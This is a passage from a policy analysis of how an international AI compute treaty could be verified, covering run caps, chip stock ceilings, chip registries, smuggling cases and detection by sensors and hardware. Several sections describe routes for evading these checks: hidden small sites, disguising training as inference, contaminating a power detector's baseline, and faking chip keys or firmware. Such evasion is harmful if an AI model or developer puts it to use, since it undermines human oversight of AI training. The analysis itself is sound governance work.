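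Covenant-72B was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on some tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is far behind the frontier models of 2026.

Spreading a run across sites has two drawbacks. Chips sit idle while the sites exchange data, but this has become a minor problem. In Covenant-72B, each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The larger drawback is that the model learns less from each operation, because its copies at different sites drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000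 sites gives a factor of 6, though Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive.

A run cap in FLOP still applies when a developer splits training across sites, because it counts every operation, including those wasted through drift between copies. A developer with eight sites would need about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a run of 10^24 FLOP at a single site, and so would reach the cap with a weaker model. A national stock ceiling also still applies, since it counts chips wherever they are, and a less efficient run needs more chips or more time.

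Spreading a run across sites weakens the cluster limit most. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that clusters below MIRI's limit could together exceed its run cap, but that a chip registry would still constrain such a run because it needs more hardware. MIRI's definition of a cluster covers this case on paper, and countries may not split up clusters to avoid the rule. But inspectors lose the evidence they would look for, such as a large building, a heavy power supply or a very fast connection. Lidin and colleagues kept each site's download speed within 500 megabits per second, a fiftieth of the bandwidth in MIRI's definition. Aguirre's permission system applies to fast-linked clusters, so a slow-linked run might also fall outside its wording.

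Stock ceilings avoid this problem only if they apply to a large enough unit. A ceiling for each site would fail in the same way as the cluster limit. A ceiling for each company would have missed a project like Covenant-72B, which had dozens of participants, and even national ceilings could miss a run spread across several countries. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than data centres.

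Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade. The largest decentralised runs have been growing about twentyfold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, so catching up would take about five and a half years even if both trends continued. Volunteers may also be unable to gather enough chips. That is reassuring for a treaty with a high cap but much less so for MIRI's, because Covenant-72B had already used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's ban begins. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is about 2,000 times the size of that run, and decentralised runs would take about two and a half years to reach it at twentyfold annual growth.

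Mueller, the strongest sceptic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would take unrealistic control over computing in general. This is a serious objection to a treaty that depends on spotting clusters. It is weaker against controls at the factory, because a developer who spreads chips over a hundred sites still has to get them from the same few manufacturers.

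### Which limit guards which route

The table below assumes a treaty with MIRI's cluster limit and run cap, plus a national stock ceiling, which MIRI's draft lacks. "Barrier" means the attempt would break the limit and inspectors have some way to notice. "On paper" means the attempt would break the limit but inspectors have no way to see it. "Limits size" means the ceiling does not stop the run but restricts its size.

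| Route | Stock ceiling | Cluster limit | Run cap | Can one failure defeat more than one limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips, undeclared run | Limits size | None | Barrier | No, there is only one barrier |
| One project split into several runs | Limits size | None | Barrier only if the treaty adds the runs together | No, there is at most one barrier |
| Old chips never declared | Barrier if the total exceeds the allowance | Barrier | On paper | Yes, if nobody finds the chips |
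| New chips diverted | Barrier, through tracking from the factory | Barrier, through searches | On paper | Yes, if the factory records are false |
| One run over many small sites, declared chips | Limits size | Weak | Barrier | No, the run cap is a backup |
| One run over many small sites, hidden chips | Barrier if the total exceeds the allowance | Weak | On paper | Yes, if nobody finds the chips |
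| Chips outside the legal definition | None | None | On paper | Yes, one omission removes the chips from both counts and the site from view |

Two limits back each other up on a route if an attempt has to get past both and the second can still expose it after the first has failed. The clearest case in the table is a run spread over many small sites with declared chips. The cluster limit may miss it, but inspectors who check what the chips at each site are doing can still discover it. *A Narrow Path* provides another example, because its speed limit applies everywhere, including in licensed facilities. A developer in one of those facilities who wanted to exceed the cap within a few months would need an illegally fast cluster and would also have to keep the run from being noticed.

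On most other routes, only one of the two limits applies, as is the case inside and outside the declared facilities in MIRI's draft. Suppose that inspectors miss 10% of forbidden runs in declared facilities and 30% of those on hidden chips. An informed opponent would use hidden chips and succeed 30% of the time, even if monitoring of declared facilities became perfect. Multiplying the two rates to get 3% would be a mistake, because no run has to pass both checks.

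Both limits are still necessary in such a design. Without the run cap, developers could train anything in the world's largest data centres, and without the cluster limit, they could move their training runs to undeclared sites. But an assessor should give no credit for redundancy where only one limit blocks each route.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares its three groups of measures (controls in the hardware, tracking, and legal rules such as production caps) to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. On this description, the measures are not backups for one another. If a system needs all three parts, and each works 90% of the time independently of the others, the system works 73% of the time. If any one of those parts were enough, the system would fail once in a thousand cases. Documents that describe a treaty's measures as "layers" may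 mean either arrangement.

### What a stock ceiling does after the run cap fails

When a developer breaks the run cap on declared chips, a stock ceiling restricts how large the run can get. With H100s at half their rated 16-bit speed, a hundred days of training gives the following totals:

| Chips available | Largest run in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100,000 H100s | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
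| 1 million H100s | 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

Every row exceeds MIRI's cap by a wide margin. A country's ceiling would have to be about 64 H100s to keep it from reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year. For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling would be about 64,000 H100s, roughly a fifth of the capacity of the largest data centres that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. Few governments with an AI industry would accept that as a national total.

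A training run can exceed MIRI's cap with fewer than 800 chips. In August 2026, Marin, an open academic research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. The plan is to train on 18 trillion tokens over about three months (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, which hold 72 chips each, for a planned total of about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That total would be nearly three times MIRI's cap, and no plausible national ceiling on chip stocks would rule out so few chips.

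On this route, a stock ceiling therefore limits the damage, and an assessor should not count it as a second barrier. Cutting a country's chips tenfold makes the records easier to check but otherwise leaves the chance of an undetected run roughly unchanged. It also cuts the size of the run tenfold, which could matter a great deal if danger grows with size, and gives inspectors more time. If they discover a run after 30 days, a developer with 10,000 H100s will have reached 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and one with a million will have reached 1.3 × 10^27.

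Containment matters most in a breakout, the arms-control term for a country openly leaving an agreement. The run cap then has no force, and what the country can train depends on the chips it already has. MIRI's draft lets the treaty's governing council limit annual chip production so that a country that withdrew would need longer to build a dangerous system, giving other governments more time to respond.

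## Checking whether both limits depend on the same chip records

Hidden chips can defeat the run cap as well as the stock ceiling, largely because a chip missing from inspectors' records can escape both checks. To enforce the ceiling, inspectors need a list of which chips exist and who holds them. To enforce the cap, they need to know which chips' past activity to examine, and the most detailed proposal for doing so starts from the same list.

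### Building the list

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains how governments could compile such a list. Monitors would start at the factories that can make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the range that efficient AI chips need. There were fewer than two dozen of these factories in 2023. Monitors could film the key machines, count the output, and track sales of lithography equipment to spot new factories. The silicon wafers then go to other plants for cutting and packaging, and the last holder would be responsible for any that disappear along the way. When a chip reaches its buyer, monitors would enter its serial number and owner in a directory, and someone would have to update the entry if the chip is resold or damaged.

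Shavit worried about packaging because more companies packaged chips than made wafers. This seems to be less of a problem for today's AI chips, since Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need and has no rival of comparable scale.

Chips sold before the agreement would have no such chain of custody. Inspectors would have to trace them through sales records and owners' declarations, then count them in person. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's survey, such visits could begin almost immediately because they need no new technology. Chips could also report their own rough location by timing signals to several servers, but a well-equipped attacker could fake the location on existing chip models.

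Once the list of chips exists, inspectors can check a stock ceiling by adding up the entries. Suppose a country may hold 1 million H100-equivalents and the list shows 950,000, so the country appears to comply. If it also holds 100,000 that nobody listed, it is 50,000 over the ceiling, and rechecking the addition would not reveal the excess.

### Sampling chips to enforce a run cap

In Shavit's scheme for enforcing rules on training, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) randomly picks moments to copy the part of the AI model in the chip's memory and store a short digital fingerprint of it. In his example, this happens every ten days on average. The developer has to keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

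Inspectors later pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for physical signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the owner must produce the transcript of the run that led to it, and inspectors repeat parts of that run on computers both sides trust. If the results match, the transcript shows how much computation the run used. Shavit left the large problem of finding an efficient method that provably catches forged transcripts to later research.

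The number of chips to inspect follows from a formula. Let H be the run cap, a the operations one chip performs in a day, C the number of chips on the list, f the average number of fingerprints a chip stores per day, and T the number of days, used here both for the length of the run and for the interval between rounds of inspection. A run of size H needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip took part and holds a fingerprint from the run is

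q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T))

To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to sample s chips, where

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

If each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, as Shavit assumes, a 30-day run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP needs 386 chips. With a stock of 100,000 H100s, q is about 0.37%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors must examine 627 chips a month, or about 7,600 a year. That 90% chance applies only to runs of at least twice the cap, because a fingerprint from before the run reached the cap doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors can compensate by using a smaller H.

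Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit also considers treating all the world's chips as one stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the treaty body would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would need about ten times as many inspectors.

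All these figures assume that the chips in the run are on the list. Suppose the developer in the first example uses unlisted chips for half of the 386. The same 627 inspections then have only a 68% chance of catching the run. If nine-tenths of the chips are unlisted, the chance drops to 21%. If all of them are unlisted, the chance is zero, even if inspectors check every listed chip every day.

Shavit acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to find them. He concludes that these chips set a minimum size below which the scheme cannot reliably detect a training run. Some listed chips would also need exemptions, because inspectors have no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

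The compute accounting described earlier has the same weakness, because an operator accounts only for the hours of chips that inspectors know about.

Random sampling can catch one kind of error in the list. If inspectors ask to see a listed chip and the owner can't produce it, they know something is wrong. If 1% of the entries in a directory of 100,000 chips were false, 627 random checks would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. Inspections for the run cap would therefore help the stock ceiling when a listed chip has left its site, but not when the chip was never listed.

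### How complete today's records are

No government or international body has published a directory like Shavit's. The nearest public equivalent is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Koopmanschap and Barten take their count of 20.2 million frontier chips from it. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million of these chips to a particular company. Of those, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

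These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch described as about 5% of the world total, implying a total of around 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about the same quantity to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. At this level of precision, a bookkeeping mistake would be hard to distinguish from a very large secret stockpile.

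Epoch AI estimates who owns chips mainly from chip makers' revenue, reported prices and analysts' estimates of who bought what. It did not set out to build a register. Nvidia, for example, discloses that its largest cloud customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts divide that share among Microsoft, Meta and the others. Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown by owner for about a quarter of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips.

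Inspectors who know who owns the chips may still not know which building they are in, and they need a location before they can sample anything. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI can name an owner for 78% of the world's frontier chips but has located sites containing 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a government with tax records and powers of search could do far better.

Any count also goes out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the total of 20.2 million describes the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's other estimates suggest, the stock may have reached about 60 million by December 2026. Records three months out of date would miss about a quarter of the stock. Delays of about that length are plausible because chip makers record a sale when they deliver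 to a server assembler, and the final owner may not switch the chips on until weeks or months later.

### Finding sites that nobody listed

Inspectors need another way to find sites that are missing from the list. Satellite images are an obvious choice because taking them doesn't require the inspected country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that these images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

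Cooling equipment reveals a large site. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

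The direct evidence is much weaker than the engineering argument. It comes from a classifier Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which identified every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's true detection limit could be well below 10.

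Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If an operator does conceal one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think those at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

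The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of the proposed caps. Like the two-year figure for 16 chips, these times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

| Hidden site | Would satellites find it? | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | No | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
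| 10,000 | Borderline | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, unless well concealed | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |

Sites too small for satellites to detect are a much bigger problem for a low cap than for a high one. A site at the edge of what satellites can detect would exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. To make sure that a hidden run took at least a year to reach that cap, inspectors would have to find every site with more than 32 H100s. For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, they would have to find every site with more than 32,000, which satellites can easily do if nobody hides the sites.

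That conclusion holds only for a single site. Someone who linked ten undetected sites of 9,000 H100s each could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 130 days, but they would need 90,000 chips that no inspector knew about.

### Chips that export records missed

Smuggling despite American export controls provides some evidence on whether anyone could obtain that many. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

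Epoch AI reached this estimate by combining two calculations. For the first, it started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or are missing. It discounted that total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up by assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, which gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring because several cases appear in both sets of evidence. The detection rate is also based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

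The market evidence is rough. In earlier work, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS thought this figure was unreliable.

More recent claims are higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch AI estimates that a large Texan data centre has about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, though the total would be lower if more of the chips were old. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users access remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

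In the largest prosecution so far, the records looked correct even after the chips had gone elsewhere. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The company's documents named it as the final user. Prosecutors allege that the three defendants and their partners sent many of the servers on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of 2025.

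EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that auditors sent by the manufacturer, Super Micro, recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas. Some allegedly reappeared, with changed serial-number labels, for a Commerce Department inspection. One defendant, the broker Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant remains at large.

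The audit failed because it relied on counting boxes and reading labels. Shavit's inspectors would probably have exposed the replicas, since they would also read the serial number and activity log from the chip itself. But the real servers were already gone by then, so the inspectors would have learned that chips were missing but not where they were. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in this case held the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s. A single hidden cluster containing all of them could have reached 10^27 FLOP in 83 days, so even the high cap is vulnerable to diversion at that scale.

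Much smaller cases would be enough to break a low cap. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 over at least $160 million of chips that they and others exported or tried to export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China. Together, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in less than a week.

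In another case, in Tampa, the recorded buyer was Janford Realtor, a property firm that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. The sales record named the buyer correctly but did not help in finding the chips.

Smuggling is an imperfect guide to cheating on a treaty. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so Chinese police had no reason to look for them, whereas a treaty would require China to help. But the cheater under a treaty might be a government that controls its own customs officers and police. The smuggling cases do show that hundreds of thousands of chips can go untracked despite ordinary commercial paperwork.

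### Evidence from outside the list

Supporters of chip limits can reply that inspectors don't depend on the list alone. A data centre can also be detected through its electricity use, building work and specialised equipment, or through employees who may reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests collecting records from the suppliers of all a data centre's specialised parts, not just its AI chips, and visiting during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart add infrared imaging, since a busy data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

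Customs statistics have already revealed signs of smuggling that chip sales records did not. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap fits the court cases, though it does not prove smuggling. In October 2026, for instance, American prosecutors accused a Californian executive of using false paperwork to send $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

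These sources differ in how separate they are from the chip list and in what else they need:

| Evidence | Separate from the chip list? | Good at finding small sites? | Works without the host government's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and chip sales records | No, the list comes from them | Yes, if accurate | Only where the seller is abroad |
| Satellite images | Yes | No | Yes |
| Electricity records | Yes | No | No |
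| Records of other data-centre suppliers | Mostly | Rarely | Only where the supplier is abroad |
| Customs statistics | Partly, since false shipping papers can affect both | They reveal shipments, not sites | Partly, since two countries record each shipment |
| Insiders and intelligence | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, with difficulty |

Satellites and electricity records don't rely on the chip list, but small sites are hard to find with either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, about the demand of 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use similar amounts of power. Small sites also employ fewer people who might inform. Combining these methods therefore helps much less against a 100-chip site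 than one would expect from the number of methods.

Even where power data are good, the remaining uncertainty in a chip count can cover enough chips to exceed a low cap on training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the American cloud company CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. As a check, it multiplied CoreWeave's total power capacity by the computing per megawatt at another large site, which gave 734,000. The two figures agree within about 6%, which is good for outside researchers, but the difference of 47,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in six hours.

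Outside evidence also does not make the two limits independent. A satellite image that reveals an unlisted site helps enforce both, because inspectors can then count the chips and examine what they have been used for. If the search misses the site, inspectors can do neither. In the beta-factor model, searching makes this common cause of failure rarer, but it still affects both limits when it occurs. An assessor should therefore estimate how likely a site of the relevant size is to stay hidden, and use that figure as the probability that both limits fail because of a hidden site.

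### Old chips as well as new ones

Registering only new chips would be much easier, and Shavit thought that older chips might gradually matter less as newer ones became more powerful. At the growth rate Emberson reports, a million unlisted H100-equivalents would fall from about 5% of the world's stock to 1.5% after one year and 0.5% after two.

MIRI's drafters also want governments to locate existing chips, so that inspectors can monitor their use or confirm that they are switched off. Locating the chips would also make them easier to destroy if a country kept violating the treaty. Hidden chips would remain just as capable even if their share of the total fell. A million H100-equivalents, if someone could use them together, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes and 10^27 in 12 days.

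How much the old chips matter depends on whether the cap stays fixed. Shavit was mainly concerned with the largest runs of the day, and if regulators raise the cap as the frontier advances, a fixed hidden stock loses importance. MIRI's cap is meant to stay low, so old chips remain just as useful to a cheater until they wear out. If a treaty also capped chip production, old chips would shrink more slowly as a share of the total. MIRI is right to include the old chips in a treaty with a fixed cap.

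National authorities would be mostly responsible for locating old chips. They could require owners to report, go through distributors' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres, while international inspectors watched. This should work well if the government wants to find the chips, but if it is hiding them, other countries would have to rely on satellites, informants and intelligence.

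MIRI's drafters also considered a staged deadline, under which owners would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 10,000 over the following month, and smaller ones later. That order matches what outsiders can verify at each stage. But it gives owners the most time to declare small sites, which are already the hardest to find.

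## Checking whether both limits depend on the same devices and software

After locating a country's chips, inspectors still have to check that the chips stay there and do only permitted work. MIRI's draft provides for continuous on-site verification at declared clusters, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive facilities rely more on automated methods and give foreign inspectors less physical access. At those sites, both limits could depend on the devices the treaty body has installed. A single flaw might then defeat both limits if the evidence for each comes from the same devices, or from different devices that share the flaw.

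### Security features inside the chip

An AI chip can report on the jobs it runs. Its maker can build in secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software. The maker can also build in a private key, a secret number that the software uses to sign its messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Baker and colleagues, describes how the software could sign a certificate for each job, recording the code, the data and the amount of computation. Inspectors with a complete set of certificates could add up the computation used to train a model and compare it with the run cap.

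The same hardware can help enforce a stock ceiling. The chip can use its private key to sign the timed signals that show roughly where it is. Designers could also add a compliance lock, which limits what the chip can do unless inspectors keep renewing its licence. A locked chip would be of little use even at a site nobody ever found.

On-chip features give the most direct view of what a chip is doing, but they are far from ready. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a related feature that lets several parties run an agreed program on data none of them can read. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that rates the technological readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low because no functional prototypes exist. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that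 older chips may lack any built-in security.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies data as it passes between racks, servers or chips, so inspectors can compare a sample with the work the operator declared. This helps enforce the run cap at known sites, but it can't reveal chips elsewhere.

The closer a tap is to the chip, the more data it captures. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors could store only samples. Links between individual chips are even faster, and tapping them would require redesigning proprietary hardware. Inspectors also can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the keys. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to prove, even from readable traffic, that a cluster ran only the declared program.

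*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an easier place for the tap, at the boundary between the data centre and the outside world. A gateway there computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors can later demand the original data for randomly chosen hashes. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 of these checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one of the misreported records.

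The gateway so far exists only as a design and a software simulation. It would make a secretly trained model hard to move out of the site, but it would not directly prevent the training. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a site with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits a second in its ordinary outputs, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that making AI outputs more exactly reproducible would close most of that leak. But a developer who used the forbidden model inside the same building would not need to move it.

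Network equipment can also obstruct a training run without anyone reading the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a connection to everything else that is fast enough for text answers but too slow for training updates. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology. Training methods that exchange little data, such as DiLoCo, would probably make this less effective.

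### Sensors outside the chip

Training draws electricity in a recognisable pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

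They then disguised training as inference in four ways. Even when the detector had not seen a disguise before, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixes small updates to a few parameters with ordinary inference, only 48–88% of the time, but an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28–69%.

Chips already have internal counters that report power and temperature, but the operator controls the software that reads them. The operator could invent the figures or replay readings recorded during permitted work. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own probe, though they have to keep the operator from tampering with it.

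*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe but compared the current with recordings of permitted work, so the detector needed no examples of cheating. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one chip and a small model.

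The baseline recording is the weak point because inspectors make it on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson mixed training into about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all the training in one test where training ran alongside inference. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Testing it with ordinary, undisguised training would not have exposed the fault either, because it still flagged nearly all of that training.

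A treaty body may be unable to put a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore examines whether a single power meter for a whole facility can reveal training. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, which makes the power draw rise and fall. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise escaped detection for a full day in up to 13% of runs. In small-scale tests, it also required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. A stock ceiling would make that disguise harder to use, because a developer with a fixed number of chips could do the extra computation only by training for longer.

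A run cap requires measuring how much training took place, which is harder than recognising training. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and the numbers being multiplied, and the operator controls all three. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100s, the worst case is 116% of the machine's capacity, which can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. An operator could actually hide at least 41%. With several further restrictions, including re-running the declared work, the worst case falls to 5.9%.

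If the same fraction held for a site with 10,000 H100s, 5.9% of its 16-bit capacity over a hundred days would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times MIRI's cap but 0.5% of a 10^27 FLOP cap. A power meter could therefore help a lot in enforcing a high cap, but enforcing MIRI's would require much finer evidence from another source.

### Six layers and hidden chips

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify an agreement with six "largely independent" layers. Three are the technical ones just described, and the other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The study draws on existing literature and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as hardware, computer security and international relations. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every problem they identified in building the layers.

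This is an informed judgement about what engineers could build, and it includes no measurements of how often the layers would fail together. Baker and colleagues also warn that people will probably be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research advances substantially.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four subgoals. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater would attack the weakest subgoal, so extra layers on the other three don't compensate for a gap there.

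A run cap at declared sites depends on the first three subgoals, while a stock ceiling depends mainly on the search for hidden chips. The table shows what each layer contributes to the two limits.

| Layer | Run cap at declared sites | Stock ceiling | Chips nobody has found | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Record code, data and operations | Report location | Useful only if the chip already has a lock | Partial versions that attackers can probably break |
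| Network taps | Compare traffic with declared work | No direct help | No help | Boundary gateway designed but not built |
| Power and other sensors | Recognise training and roughly bound hidden work | May reveal extra chips in a declared building | No help | Tests on single chips, and simulations |
| Three layers based on people | Can expose violations | Can expose violations | Can expose violations | Little new technology needed |

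Inspectors can't attach a tap or a sensor to a chip they haven't found. Baker and colleagues therefore complete each of the two off-chip layers, the tap layer and the sensor layer, with a method for hidden chips. One method tracks each chip from the factory, and the other locks whole servers inside tamper-proof cases. They note that the two methods could just as well swap layers, which suggests that neither relies much on taps or sensors.

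Tracking chips from the factory produces the same chip list whose gaps already threaten both limits. Locks would add protection because they could disable a chip missing from the list. But inspectors would first have to watch the factories and find the older chips to make sure that no unlocked ones were in circulation, so Baker and colleagues consider locks only partly redundant with the other layers. Of their six layers, only locks, the chip list and information people reveal would help against hidden chips.

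Their claim also covers only large-scale activity, which they define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at half their 16-bit speed would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at MIRI's cap is a fifth of that size, so even a complete set of layers might not be precise enough to catch it.

### One flaw behind two reports

The clearest common cause of failure is a chip that reports both its location and its work. Suppose a country close to its stock ceiling secretly imports chips that still report being abroad, then trains a forbidden model on them while they report ordinary inference. The false location reports hide the breach of the ceiling, and the false work reports hide the breach of the run cap.

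A fault in any of three places could produce this result:

- **The key.** Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location. If the chip signs its work certificates with the same key, those can be faked too. Where every chip has its own key, a cheater would need to extract one for each chip involved.
- **The firmware.** A flaw in the built-in software could affect every chip of that model at once. Manufacturers often fix part of this software permanently in the chip, so they can't correct it later. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.
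- **The supplier.** The company that designed the chip normally decides which system software it will accept. If that company, or the government it answers to, is helping the cheater, secure boot may approve the wrong software.

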